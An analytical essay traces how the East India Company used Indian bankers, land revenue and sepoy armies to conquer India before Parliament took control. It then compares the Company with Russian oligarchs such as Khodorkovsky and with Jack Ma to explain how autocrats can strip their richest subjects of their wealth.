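Indian bankers largely financed the Company's most famous victory. The Jagat Seths, a family whose title meant "bankers of the world", controlled the minting and transfer of Bengal's revenues. They had lent the Company an average of 400,000 rupees a year between 1718 and 1730. Siraj ud-Daula demanded 30 million rupees from them, and when the head of the house, Mahtab Rai, said this was impossible, Siraj struck him.

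In March 1757 Clive was preparing to send his troops back to Madras when the Seths' envoys invited him to join a coup that would put Mir Jafar, a senior commander in the nawab's army, on the throne. The two sides met at Plassey on 23 June. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) puts the Company's force at 3,000 and the nawab's at 50,000. He quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Mir Jafar kept his large contingent out of the fighting, and the nawab fled.

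The plot avoided the main problems that had ruined private coups. Mir Jafar was a general with troops of his own, so the plotters did not have to win over thousands of soldiers one by one. The Company brought a force that would fight regardless of what the nawab's officers decided. Bengal's treasury could repay everyone afterwards, and Clive alone received £234,000.

The bankers fared worse. Mir Qasim, who replaced Mir Jafar as nawab, had Mahtab Rai and his cousin killed in 1763, and in 1782 the Company made a rival house the government's banker. The Seths had paid to change the ruler, but they had no army to protect them from Mir Qasim. The Company, their partner, had soldiers and ended up in control of the province.

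At first the Company did not govern Bengal either. *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State* (Roy, 2023) describes it as "more a kingmaker than the king" until 1764. That year Mir Qasim fought the Company at Buxar alongside the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. About 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opposing troops.

### The diwani and the loop that followed

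In August 1765 the defeated emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect land revenue, in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year and gave the nawab an allowance. A Mughal diwan had traditionally collected the taxes, paid for the army and the nawab's government, and sent the remainder to Delhi. The Company's directors, who meant to keep the remainder, wrote in 1766 that this was not the office they wished to perform.

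The three provinces had yielded about £2.6 million in revenue in 1764. The Company's share capital, which its investors had built up over generations, was about £3.2 million. The diwani therefore gave the Company a yearly revenue, before costs, equal to about four-fifths of its share capital.

The revenue made further conquest possible through a loop:

1. The Company collected land tax.
2. Indian bankers lent to it because they expected the tax to repay them.
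3. Taxes and loans together paid a standing army of sepoys.
4. The army won new territory, or forced rulers to pay for the Company's protection.
5. The new income supported more loans and more soldiers.

The table combines Roy's figures for revenue, debt and the army with Dalrymple's figure for the army in 1798.

| Period | Yearly revenue of British India | Company army | Debt as a share of yearly revenue |
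|---|---|---|---|
| 1757–64 | £3 million (1764) | 3,000 at Plassey | – |
| 1793–1800 | £8 million (1800) | 115,000 (1798) | 120% (1793) |
| 1808–18 | £13 million (1818) | 153,000 (1808) | over 300% (1809) |
| 1832–33 | – | 130,000 (1832) | 200% (1833) |
| 1853 | £21 million | – | – |

Estimates of the army's size at its height vary widely. Dalrymple's essay in DT Next gives some 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army. In Outlook India, he writes that the army grew from 115,000 to 155,000 within a few years of 1798 and reached 195,000 in the following decade. The parliamentary report behind Roy's figure counted a standing army of 153,000 in 1808, while the National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. The higher totals may include irregular troops and local contingents. The figure of 200,000 by 1803 looks too high for regular soldiers alone.

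The loop was also slower than the list of conquests suggests. Between 1764 and 1818 the Company's revenue grew by about 2.7% a year, while its forces took roughly 70% of revenue. For every £100 it spent on the army, yearly revenue therefore rose by about

£100 × 0.027 / 0.7 ≈ £4

This is only a rough average. Some of the growth came from taxing old territory more heavily, and the army protected revenue the Company already had. But borrowing in India cost about 10% a year, so a typical war fought on credit cost more in interest than it soon brought in as revenue. That helps explain why the debt grew faster than revenue until 1809.

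The Company kept fighting partly because its officials in India, rather than its shareholders, started its wars. These officials feared neighbouring powers and could win fame and fortune in a campaign, and London's orders took months to arrive. The shareholders had not planned to acquire India, and for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream opinion in British politics condemned conquest as bad for a trading company.

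#### Why the sepoys obeyed

British officers commanded the Company's mostly Indian army. The Company could not appeal to its soldiers' patriotism or religion, so it relied on pay and status. Regular revenue let it pay wages steadily, and it gave pensions or land to long-serving soldiers. In Madras, for example, a soldier could retire on half pay after 22 years. None of the Indian armies that Roy studied had a pension plan. A pension gives a soldier a lasting reason to want his employer to survive, which a one-off reward from a plotter does not.

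The Bengal army also gave its high-caste recruits a standing they often lacked in their villages. Most had not held an established place in another ruler's army, so they had fewer rival loyalties. The Company bought a good deal of loyalty with money, but this required a tax income that would last for decades.

### Why rivals could not keep up

Indian rulers also taxed land, borrowed from bankers and hired European officers. Roy begins his explanation of why the Company beat them by showing that both sides devoted similar shares of their income to war. Military spending took 81% of the Company's revenue in 1796–97 and about 80% of the revenue of the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha confederacy in western India, around 1780. Awadh paid 74% of its revenue for defence, most of it to the Company. The difference was that the Company's revenue grew, while the Peshwa's fell from £4 million in 1765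 to £2.1 million in 1813.

Geography explains part of this. Land on the Ganges floodplain could be up to four times as productive as land in the dry interior. In 1795 Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile, compared with £14 in Mysore after the Company defeated it in 1799. A ruler of a poor, hilly state had to control several times as much land to raise the same revenue.

But Bengal had been just as fertile under the nawabs, who struggled to defend it. Roy therefore gives as much weight to how rulers dealt with the intermediaries between them and the taxpayer. Indian rulers often paid a military commander by giving him the right to tax a district. This saved cash during a war, but the commander then had his own income and troops and could withhold both. With less money, the ruler relied more on irregular soldiers and gave away more tax rights to keep his allies, a cycle that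 was the reverse of the Company's.

At Panipat in 1761, where an Afghan-led coalition crushed the Marathas, irregulars and camp followers outnumbered the Maratha regulars by eight to one. Commanders looked after their own troops and tended to leave when a battle seemed lost, which made defeat more likely. As in a coup, each commander's choice depended on what he expected the others to do.

The local magnates in Bengal were the *zamindars*, who collected tax from peasants and often kept armed men. The Company's Permanent Settlement of 1793 made them landowners, with legal title to land they could sell, mortgage or defend in court. In exchange, they owed the Company a tax that was fixed for ever at a level most could not easily pay. If they defaulted, the Company auctioned their land. Many large estates broke up, bankers and officials bought the pieces, and the zamindars' military power soon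 disappeared.

Roy credits this approach with raising Bengal's revenue from about £2 million under the last nawabs to more than £5 million 25 years after the takeover. But 25 years after 1765 is 1790, three years before the Settlement, so the auctions, land surveys and courts that the Company introduced from about 1770 are a more plausible cause. The size of the increase is also uncertain. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2021) cites the historian Peter Marshall's finding that land revenue in Bengal and Orissa was only 20% higher in real terms in the early 1790s than in 1757. Roy's figures are not adjusted for inflation and probably include customs, salt and opium. The Company certainly extracted more revenue overall, but the increase from land may have been small.

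#### Bankers, violence and the order of events

Dalrymple argues that bankers were central to the Company's rise. He accepts that European tactics gave the Company an early advantage, but argues that this advantage had faded by the mid-1760s. Maratha forces surrounded and defeated a Company army in 1779, and the next year Mysore destroyed a force of 3,800 at Pollilur. After that, victory depended on who could raise cash fastest. By the end of the century, Bengal gave the Company a surplus of 25 million rupees a year, while the Maratha leader Mahadji Scindia netted 1.2 million from Malwa, not counting what he raised elsewhere.

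Dalrymple attributes the Company's rise ultimately to money. Bankers competed to lend to the Company and sent agents to travel with its troops. It had a reputation for paying its debts and, as one Indian writer of the time observed, did not seize the wealth of rich merchants. Its debt in India more than tripled between 1798 and 1806.

Roy objects that bankers support the side that can repay them, so their backing results from a government's strength more than it creates that strength. The dispute is partly about dates. In 1757 the Company had no provincial tax base, and the Seths' support helped it get one, so Dalrymple is right about Plassey. By 1798 the Company had the largest surplus in India to offer as security, and lending to it was good business. Roy's account fits this later period better, when most of the conquest took place.

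Dalrymple also stresses the Company's violence and calls Clive a "corporate predator". Violence was essential, since the emperor would never have granted the diwani without his defeat at Buxar. But Roy points out that the Marathas, Afghans and Mysore also raided and demanded protection money. Violence therefore explains how the Company took its revenue much better than it explains why the Company won.

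### Trading profit or taxes

Before 1757 the Company paid for Indian goods mainly with silver from Europe. It paid for its forts and early garrisons with trading profit and shareholders' capital. The Plassey campaign drew on the Company's trade, the Crown's ships, the Seths' money and Bengal's own treasury.

After 1765 Indian taxpayers bore nearly all the cost of the Company's wars. Roy estimates that the Company raised 90% of its war finance in India, even though credit was twice as expensive there as in England. The remaining tenth or so came from London, where the Company sold its Asian goods and made its trading profit. Some of that money was borrowed too, so trading profit probably covered less than a tenth of the total.

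If the shareholders had given up their whole dividend, they would have covered a roughly estimated 11% of the army's cost in 1800. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940) gives a dividend of 10.5% in 1793, which came to £630,000 a year on the £6 million of capital that the Company had soon afterwards. An army that took 70% of revenue in 1800 would have cost £5.6 million.

Taxes paid for much of the Company's trade. Nogues-Marco, who reconstructed the Company's budgets, finds that it virtually stopped sending silver to India after 1757 and used land revenue to buy the goods it shipped to London. The charters of 1793 and 1813 set the order in which the Company could spend the income from its territories. The costs of collection came first, followed by the army and navy, interest on debt, civil and commercial staff, and finally goods for Britain.

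This makes the Company's debt hard to classify. Roy treats it mainly as war debt, since revenue could not cover the cost of the campaigns. Nogues-Marco separates debt from governing and debt from trade, and attributes £30.2 million to trade by 1815. But both may be describing the same shortfall, because the Company had to borrow for whichever expense the land tax did not cover, whether its soldiers or its cargoes of tea and cotton. Thomas Macaulay, who helped steer the 1833 charter act through Parliament, said that dividing the debts between the Company's roles as trader and sovereign was more a political problem than an arithmetical one.

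Trade still mattered in ways that the budgets don't show. It brought the Company to Bengal and earned it a reputation for repaying its debts. The ports had foundries and skilled workers, and the Bengal army had a near-monopoly on saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder. Rich rivals without these advantages could not simply copy the Company.

#### What the taxpayers paid

Cultivators had to finance this through the land tax, which made up more than three-quarters of the Company's Indian revenue in 1787–88 and still half in 1857–58, when opium brought in almost a fifth. In some districts the tax took half the gross harvest or more. Nogues-Marco cites historians who say that several Mughal emperors had demanded as much but had often accepted less after a bad harvest.

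During the Bengal famine of 1769–70, the Company kept collecting revenue while people starved. Robins notes that estimates of the deaths range from one million to ten million, and Nogues-Marco puts them at 30% of a population of 10 million. Between 1788 and 1858, the Company devoted on average nearly 70% of its spending to the military and about 3% to buildings, roads, irrigation and other public works.

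### How Parliament took control

The British state wanted a share of Bengal's revenue almost at once, and from 1767 it made the Company pay £400,000 a year. Investors expected enormous profits, and the share price peaked in 1769. The Company then faced the famine, heavy military costs and dividends it could not afford. On 8 June 1772 the Scottish banker Alexander Fordyce, who had speculated heavily in the Company's shares, fled with debts of £550,000. Other banks failed, and by autumn the Company's directors were asking for a bailout.

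The Company had an army, a rich province and millions of pounds in yearly revenue, but not enough cash in London to pay its bills. The government lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. Parliament also passed the Tea Act to help the Company sell its surplus tea, and the act provoked the Boston Tea Party.

The loan was the state's first large opening, and later laws took the Company's powers away in stages.

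| Law | What the state took or changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | Limited dividends and created a governor-general | Trade, the army and most daily government |
| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | Gave a board of ministers control over Indian government and revenue | Trade, the army and most appointments |
| Charter Act, 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India | The China monopoly and Indian administration |
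| Charter Act, 1833 | Ended all its trade | Administration, in trust for the Crown, and its dividend |
| Government of India Act, 1858 | Transferred the government and army to the Crown | Little except the dividend |

Pitt's India Act made the biggest difference to who decided policy. Shareholders had been able to overturn the directors' decisions, but after the act they could not veto anything that the directors had proposed and the ministers' Board of Control had approved. According to Philips, Henry Dundas, who led the Board of Control, also used his influence with shareholders to get his preferred candidates elected as directors.

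Bérubé (2020) argues in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* that Parliament's reform of the Company's finances and use of force shaped the new British empire in India. On this view, Parliament took over a system of conquest more than it ended one. The later wars support this view, since the Company made its largest conquests after 1784, under ministers' supervision.

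#### An army that could not protect its owners

The Company never used its army against Parliament, and it probably could not have. Its soldiers were in India, while its directors and most of its shareholders lived within reach of British courts. Its officers were British subjects with families and property at home, and they had no reason to commit treason for the Company's profit. Crown regiments served beside the Company's troops, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea route between India and Britain.

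The Company's charter also came up for renewal every twenty years, which let Parliament renegotiate its terms without having to seize anything by force. The directors had never met most of their soldiers, and even Wallenstein and Prigozhin, who led their men in person, could not turn them against the state.

In 1857 the Company lost much of its army when sepoys of the Bengal army mutinied. Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. The sepoys' real wages had fallen, and British commanders had dropped many of the customs that gave high-caste soldiers their standing. Crown regiments and loyal Indian units put down the rising in a war that, by Dalrymple's account, killed hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament abolished Company rule in 1858.

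The shareholders did well financially even though the Company lost its power to the state, because the 1833 act had made Indian taxpayers compensate them. The act charged the Company's debts, including those from trade, to the revenues of India. It also guaranteed the shareholders' dividend from the same source until the government bought them out in 1874.

### Shareholders in Parliament

The Company's influence in London helps explain why ending its rule took 85 years from the first major act of Parliament. In 1693 it was using shares to buy the favour of ministers and members of Parliament, and a parliamentary investigation found it guilty of bribery. It later backed friendly candidates, while men who had made fortunes in India, such as Clive, bought seats for themselves and their allies.

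Estimates of how many MPs had a stake in the Company differ widely. Dalrymple's DT Next essay says that around 40% of MPs held its shares at the time of the 1772 crisis, which would be about 220 of the House's 558 members. But The Spectator's *Parliamentary Influence of the East India Company*, from January 1831, lists ten directors and 51 "Proprietors and others", or 61 of 658 MPs (9%).

The counts probably differ mostly because they come from different dates. Bowen (2009), in *People*, describes how speculation and infighting in the 1760s quickly transformed the body of several thousand shareholders. A count from the end of that boom should be higher than one from 1831, when the Company had lost its Indian monopoly.

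The definitions may differ as well. The Spectator was interested in votes at the Company's meetings, and Philips explains that a shareholder needed £1,000 of stock to vote in a ballot. The 40% may include MPs who held less. Neither figure is a count of MPs who voted together as a disciplined party. The 61 MPs with identifiable ties are a better guide to the Company's strength in the Commons in 1831, while the 40% shows how many MPs might have lost money if the Company had collapsed in 1772.

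Dalrymple also writes that around one in 20 MPs sat on the Company's board, which would be about 28 people. The board had only 24 seats, so the figure cannot describe the Commons at one time unless it includes former directors.

#### How the delay worked

In 1772, MPs' shareholdings in the Company made a rescue more likely. Its failure would have damaged the public finances and perhaps those of MPs who held shares. Parliament could still regulate the Company, because rules that kept it solvent also protected the shares.

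By 1831 Company jobs were probably more useful than Company shares for winning influence in Parliament. The voting stock of the directors and other shareholders in Parliament was worth £220,000, or about £3,600 per member. The ten directors in the Commons could give away appointments worth about £250,000 every year. A post as a Company clerk in India was worth £5,000. A director could therefore offer a fellow MP a career for his son, which was a bigger favour than a small rise in the share price.

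The electoral system also helped the Company. Of the 51 members who were not directors, 28 sat for "proprietary boroughs", where a patron controlled the seat. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many such seats, and a year later Parliament ended the Company's trade. The reform may have contributed to that decision, but free traders had been attacking the monopoly for decades and might have won anyway.

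The sixty-one shareholding MPs slowed reform, but they could not block a law alone. Parliament was often reluctant to act, and many other MPs had their own reason to preserve the Company. They feared that if the Crown took over its appointments, ministers could use them to bribe MPs. This fear helped to defeat Charles James Fox's bill of 1783, which would have put the Company under commissioners chosen by Fox's side. The next year William Pitt kept all 24 directors, partly to spread control of appointments among many people. The state also had a financial interest in the Company, since duties on its imports at one time supplied a tenth of the government's revenue.

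The impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, shows how hard it was to punish the Company's leaders. The politician Edmund Burke led the prosecution at the trial, which opened in 1788. The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

### Why so few company-states came to rule

European rulers chartered many companies with powers to wage war and govern, and most of them failed or stayed small. Phillips and Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* that these companies drove much of Europe's early expansion. Rulers who lacked money and reach could hand the cost and risk of distant ventures to investors. In Asia, the companies were too weak to conquer local rulers and usually survived by bargaining with them.

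The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was for a long time stronger than its English rival. In the 1710s it controlled about 72% of seaborne trade around the Cape, according to Dalrymple. Its directors also waged war more readily than the English did. But the spice trade declined, military costs rose, and British and French competitors took business from it. The company went bankrupt, the Dutch state took it over, and it was dissolved in 1799. It had won territory in Java and elsewhere, but no tax base on the scale of Bengal's.

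Atlantic companies did worse. The Dutch West India Company and England's Royal African Company operated closer to home, where private traders could undercut them and their governments could drag them into European wars. Phillips and Sharman think distance gave the Asian companies more freedom. The Hudson's Bay Company in Canada fits this explanation, since it lasted by staying remote and unobtrusive.

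The collapse of Mughal authority in a rich province, where bankers wanted a new ruler, helps explain why the English company acquired so much more land than the Dutch one. Distance does not explain the difference, because both companies worked thousands of miles from Europe. French rivalry also contributed. France's company, which its government largely directed, had pioneered the use of sepoys and alliances with Indian princes, and the English company armed itself in response.

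European governments revived the model in the late nineteenth century to claim territory cheaply, especially in Africa and the Pacific. By then they had larger bureaucracies, steamships and the telegraph, so they could supervise distant agents much more closely. People also increasingly saw war and government as the state's business and trade as that of private firms. Governments therefore let the new companies pay for colonies but were unwilling to share control over war and diplomacy.

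Later chartered companies had to pay the costs of governing but were not free to conquer territory that would bring in more tax. The German New Guinea Company handed its territory to the German government in 1899. Rhodes's British South Africa Company governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia for more than three decades, but lost control of its police after the Jameson Raid. Its shareholders received their first dividend in 1924, after it had stopped governing.

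## Why Russian and Chinese rulers could break their richest subjects

The East India Company's shareholders kept their dividend after Parliament took over the Company's government and army. But the owners of Yukos, once Russia's most valuable company, got nothing when the Russian state broke it up between 2003 and 2007. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, spent ten years in prison. Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators in 2020 and lost control of his finance company over the next few years.

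### A claim that other people enforce

A large fortune is mostly a set of claims. A share is an entry in a register, a bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, and an oil company has little to sell without its licence to drill. These claims have value only while registrars, bank clerks, judges and police act on them, and an autocrat can order all these people to stop.

The ruler also has several ways to attack and needs only one to work. Tax officials can reopen old returns, prosecutors can allege fraud, regulators can withdraw a licence, and a court can freeze shares before any trial. If an owner had a 50% chance of blocking each of five independent attacks, the chance of blocking all five would be about 3%. To defeat the ruler's orders, the owner would need many officials to disobey at once. Each official would face much the same choice as a soldier invited to join a coup, because disobeying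 alone can end a career without stopping the orders.

### How Khodorkovsky got Yukos

In 1995 the Russian government badly needed cash, and the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a scheme known as *loans for shares*. Selected businessmen lent the government about $800 million and held shares in 12 state companies as security. If the government failed to repay them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves.

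The organisers made little effort to hide the rigging. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes an oil company's auction in the remote Siberian town of Surgut, where the airport closed on the day of the auction and the company's own pension fund won. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* describes another, in which two linked bidders offered slightly more than the minimum and officials rejected a rival on a technicality.

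Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, won 45% of Yukos through a front company, Laguna, which bid $159 million against a minimum of $150 million. A second stake was offered at the same time, bringing the total for sale to 78% of the company, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*.

| Date | Yukos | 45% stake |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | $646 million | about $290 million |
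| End of 1999 | $235 million | about $106 million |
| 2003 | $32.8 billion | about $14.8 billion |

By 2003 the stake was worth about 93 times what Menatep had paid. Treisman thinks such comparisons are misleading. Menatep paid 45% less than the 1995 market price, but governments in ten other emerging markets had sold shares at an average discount of about 34%. By Khodorkovsky's account, Yukos also had debts of $3 billion. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win the presidency in 1996 and cancel the sales. When the businessman Boris Berezovsky was bidding for the oil company Sibneft, the investor George Soros reportedly told one of Berezovsky's associates that the shares were worth nothing.

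Four years after the auction, the Yukos stake was still worth less than Menatep had paid for it. Better management and higher oil prices then made it very valuable. Treisman's defence of the price is fairly convincing, but even at a fair price Khodorkovsky's ownership was insecure, because a rigged auction gives any later government grounds to challenge the sale. The Moscow Times (2016) reported that state investigators were still trying to prove that he had acquired Yukos illegally, with money that belonged to Menatep's customers.

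### Money and state power in the 1996 election

In January 1996 only 6% of Russians approved of President Boris Yeltsin. Some of the country's richest businessmen had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, alarmed that Zyuganov might win. They persuaded Yeltsin to replace his campaign manager with a team that included Anatoly Chubais, who had run the privatisation programme, and gave the campaign large sums, according to The New York Review of Books.

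The legal spending limit for Yeltsin's campaign was $2.9 million. The Belfer Center (1996), a research centre at Harvard, reported that private estimates of the campaign's cost ran well into the hundreds of millions. The campaign also paid journalists for favourable stories, about $1,000 for one television item. Igor Malashenko, who ran Vladimir Gusinsky's television channel NTV, took charge of the campaign's media relations.

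A European monitoring group found that Yeltsin received 53% of media coverage and Zyuganov 18%. The group also scored each positive story as +1 and each negative story as −1. Before the first round, Yeltsin's total was +492 and Zyuganov's was −313. Yeltsin won the second round by 54% to 40%.

Private money was only part of Yeltsin's advantage. The government owned two of the three national television channels, and officials told newspaper owners that their licences and leases were "under review". The government also made the central bank provide an extra $1 billion to pay for campaign promises. Many journalists supported Yeltsin because they feared that a Communist president would end press freedom.

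Loans for shares gave the lenders another reason to help Yeltsin, because they could sell the shares only after the election. But Treisman points out that rich businessmen already had plenty to fear from a Communist victory. Gusinsky won nothing in the scheme and still used NTV to help Yeltsin. The businessmen's money and advice may have decided a race that had started badly for Yeltsin. Even so, they were helping a president who already controlled the state, and the next president would inherit the same powers.

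### What the oligarchs controlled

Russians came to call these men *oligarchs*, meaning business owners rich enough to affect national politics. Some took government posts. Potanin became first deputy prime minister after the election, and Berezovsky joined the Security Council, which coordinates defence and policing. Berezovsky also took over the management of Sibneft and the airline Aeroflot and gained control of ORT, the largest television channel, according to Newsday.

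Berezovsky claimed in 1996 that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman calls this nonsense. He calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6% of GDP, and thinks a generous estimate of all their holdings would reach perhaps 15%.

A more careful count from 2003 found much greater concentration among large firms. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. Twenty-two private groups controlled 39% of the sample's sales and 42% of its jobs. Their shares of the whole economy were probably lower, since the sample left out small firms and many sectors. The oligarchs had 72% of sales in oil but only 1% in natural gas, where state-controlled Gazprom dominated.

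Russia's 26 billionaires were worth 19% of the country's annual GDP, compared with 4% for the 26 richest Americans. Bidzina Ivanishvili, who owned one of the 22 groups, later used his fortune to win control of Georgia, but he had never gained similar power from it in Russia.

The oligarchs also fought each other. In 1997 Potanin won an auction for part of Svyazinvest, the state telephone company. By Treisman's account, Gusinsky and Berezovsky were furious because the auction was honest rather than fixed in Gusinsky's favour. They used their newspapers and television channels to attack the officials responsible. The 1998 financial crash destroyed two of the leading business groups.

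### The bargain of July 2000

Most oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin when he ran for president in 2000 on a promise of law and order. Around that time Pyotr Aven, a banker and oligarch, told American diplomats that the oligarchs had no "instrument of influence" over Putin, according to a report released by the Clinton Library (2026). Aven had good reason to present the new president as independent, but his claim soon proved correct.

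In June 2000 prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days. In July they threatened to reverse the privatisation of Norilsk Nickel, a metals company that Potanin had acquired through the loans-for-shares scheme. Lambroschini (2000) reported that the businessmen themselves then asked for a meeting with Putin. About twenty of them went to the Kremlin on 28 July. According to RFE/RL (2000), Berezovsky had resigned from parliament the week before and was not invited.

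According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Putin offered to respect the oligarchs' property and leave the privatisations alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. Nobody wrote this down, but a poll a week after the meeting found that 57% of Russians knew about it. Putin alone could enforce the bargain, because no owner could sue him for breaking it and he decided what counted as opposition.

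Aris reported in *Power* that the liberal politician Boris Nemtsov had declared "the end of the oligarchs in Russia". Dikun thought the meeting had changed very little (*The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers*). Jensen (2000) observed that Putin's campaign had mostly hit the Kremlin's opponents and spared magnates close to him. This selectivity made the bargain more effective, since an owner who stayed loyal could expect to keep his company.

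Putin still let the oligarchs lobby and influence economic policy as long as they did not interfere with the presidency. They took over the main industrialists' association, met him regularly and won lower taxes. Car manufacturers got tariffs that let them charge $2,000 to $4,000 more per car, even though the tariffs delayed Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, which Putin had declared a priority.

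Gusinsky and Berezovsky soon lost their television channels. Gusinsky's media company owed money to Gazprom, which took control of his channel, NTV, in April 2001. Berezovsky, whose channel had helped make Putin president, moved to Britain in late 2000 and gave up his stake. He later sued his former partner Roman Abramovich in London, claiming that an unwritten agreement had made him part-owner of Sibneft. The deal had depended on personal trust and on friends in Yeltsin's Kremlin, and the judge rejected the claim in 2012.

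### How the state took Yukos

At a Kremlin meeting in February 2003, Khodorkovsky accused Putin's administration of corruption. He also funded opposition parties and independent media. Guriev and Rachinsky suggest that he may have thought this was allowed as long as he did not challenge Putin himself, or that he misjudged how harshly Putin would respond.

The state then took his company in five steps:

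1. In October 2003 armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane in Siberia, and prosecutors froze his group's shares in Yukos.
2. Tax officials reopened the company's returns and eventually demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties.
3. A court stopped Yukos from selling assets, so it could not raise enough money to pay.
4. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's largest production unit to an unknown firm, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days.
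5. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft bought most of what was left.

Each step used a power that most governments have in some form, and none required an army. Igor Sechin, who was both Rosneft's chairman and Putin's deputy chief of staff, reportedly planned the attack on Yukos, according to the Washington Examiner's *Putin's Power Politics*.

Oligarchs had paid for Yeltsin's campaign to gain influence, but by 2003 they increasingly paid for safety. That year they gave $150 million to United Russia, the ruling party, roughly ten times what pro-business opposition parties raised. They also gave $10 million each to renovate a palace near St Petersburg. The work cost $300 million, though a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Some donors complained anonymously that they could not refuse.

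### The security men who became rich

Many who gained from the oligarchs' fall came from the security services. In *Putin's Silovarchs* (2007), Treisman called them "silovarchs", a blend of "oligarchs" and *siloviki*, the Russian word for security and law-enforcement officials. They could use prosecutors, intelligence networks and armed force against business rivals. By 2007 Sechin chaired Rosneft, and another Kremlin official, Viktor Ivanov, chaired both Aeroflot and a missile manufacturer, according to RFE/RL. These men owed their business positions to political power.

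The security men's positions were insecure too. Treisman (2017) argued that they had captured the criminal justice system but not the state, and that the most powerful of them had influence mainly because Putin trusted them. In 2016 Putin abruptly retired three of his closest security colleagues.

Coercive power still matters more than money in discussions of who might succeed Putin. IStories' *The Mapping of Power* (2026) profiles the groups that might compete for control of Russia, including that of Viktor Zolotov, a former bodyguard who leads the National Guard. IStories gave less weight to the finance minister and the head of the central bank because neither seems to command any force.

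### Why the other oligarchs did not help

All 22 business groups could have threatened to close their companies unless Putin released Khodorkovsky. The closures would have cost Russia a huge amount, but the groups made no such threat. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) explains why they didn't, using a model of two oligarchs and a ruler.

In the model, each of two oligarchs can either run his business or raid the other's wealth through bribes and political connections. Suppose each earns 4 if both run their businesses and 2 if both raid. If only one raids, he earns 6 and his victim earns 1. Each oligarch earns more by raiding whatever the other does, so both raid and earn 2. Both would be better off under a ruler who stopped the raiding.

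A weak ruler, whom either oligarch could remove alone, cannot stop the raiding. A strong ruler, whom they could remove only together, can stop it at a cost of, say, 1. But he can then offer one oligarch 2, which is what that oligarch would get after a revolt, and take everything from the other. The ruler keeps

4 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 5

The favoured oligarch gains nothing by revolting, and the victim cannot revolt alone. Both may foresee this danger and still want a strong ruler, because in the model one of the oligarchs sometimes sets the terms instead of the ruler, and he then keeps all 7 that remain after the cost of order. The risk is worth taking if the oligarchs have enough of this bargaining power and the gains from order are large enough. Once the ruler is in power, they cannot remove him even if both regret their choice.

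The model assumes that the oligarchs cannot coordinate once the ruler is in office, so it can't prove that a united front was impossible. But the assumption fits what happened in Russia. Abramovich's Sibneft was merging with Yukos when Khodorkovsky went to jail, and within weeks Sibneft's owners called off the merger. In 2005, as Khodorkovsky was starting a prison sentence, Abramovich and his partners sold their Sibneft shares to Gazprom for about $13 billion, compared with about $100 million for a 51% stake in 1995.

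The oligarchs couldn't turn to the public either. In a poll in July 2003, 88% of Russians said all large fortunes had been acquired illegally, and 77% wanted the state to reconsider the privatisations fully or partly. Guriev and Rachinsky argue that this made Putin's threat credible, since most voters would support him if he carried it out. Defending Khodorkovsky would also have drawn attention to how the other oligarchs had acquired their companies.

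By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, rich Russians had even less reason to expect help from one another. CEPA's *Russia's Elite Hold Onto Nurse for Fear of Something Worse* recounts how the banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the "crazy war" and had to give up his Russian assets. He sold his bank shares to Potanin's company for what he said was about 3% of their real value. Prosecutors had threatened to take Norilsk Nickel from Potanin two decades earlier, and now he was profiting from another owner's forced sale. Even Prigozhin found no oligarch willing to join Wagner's mutiny in 2023.

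### Jack Ma and Ant Group

The Chinese state moved against Jack Ma although he had never funded an opposition party. In October 2020 he gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Regulators summoned him within days, and the authorities halted the sale two days before trading was due to begin.

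The sale would have raised about $34 billion, a world record. DT Next calls it a flotation of over $310 billion, but that was roughly the value of the whole company.

The authorities then fined Alibaba $2.75 billion and forced Ant to restructure. In 2023 Ma's share of the votes at Ant fell from more than half to about 6%. He largely disappeared from public life in China until February 2025, when he shook President Xi Jinping's hand at a televised meeting with business leaders.

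Ma's speech probably affected the timing, but regulators had other reasons to act. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. A regulator in a democracy might also have stepped in, but doing so at such a late stage would have been unusual, and Ma could have challenged the decision in an independent court.

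Ma lost much less than Khodorkovsky. The state took away his control of his company, but he stayed out of prison, kept most of his money and remained a billionaire. The Chinese state could be milder because it had never been as weak as Yeltsin's government. The Communist Party already controlled the courts, the main banks and the television channels, and Ma had no rival party to support. The authorities could reduce his power before he had tried to use it against them.

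### What makes seizure too costly

A ruler who takes one company frightens the owners of others. Guriev and Rachinsky found that Russians moved substantially more money abroad after the attack on Yukos. Yukos shares fell by about 80% even though oil prices were at a record high, so Khodorkovsky and his partners lost far more than the state could have gained by then.

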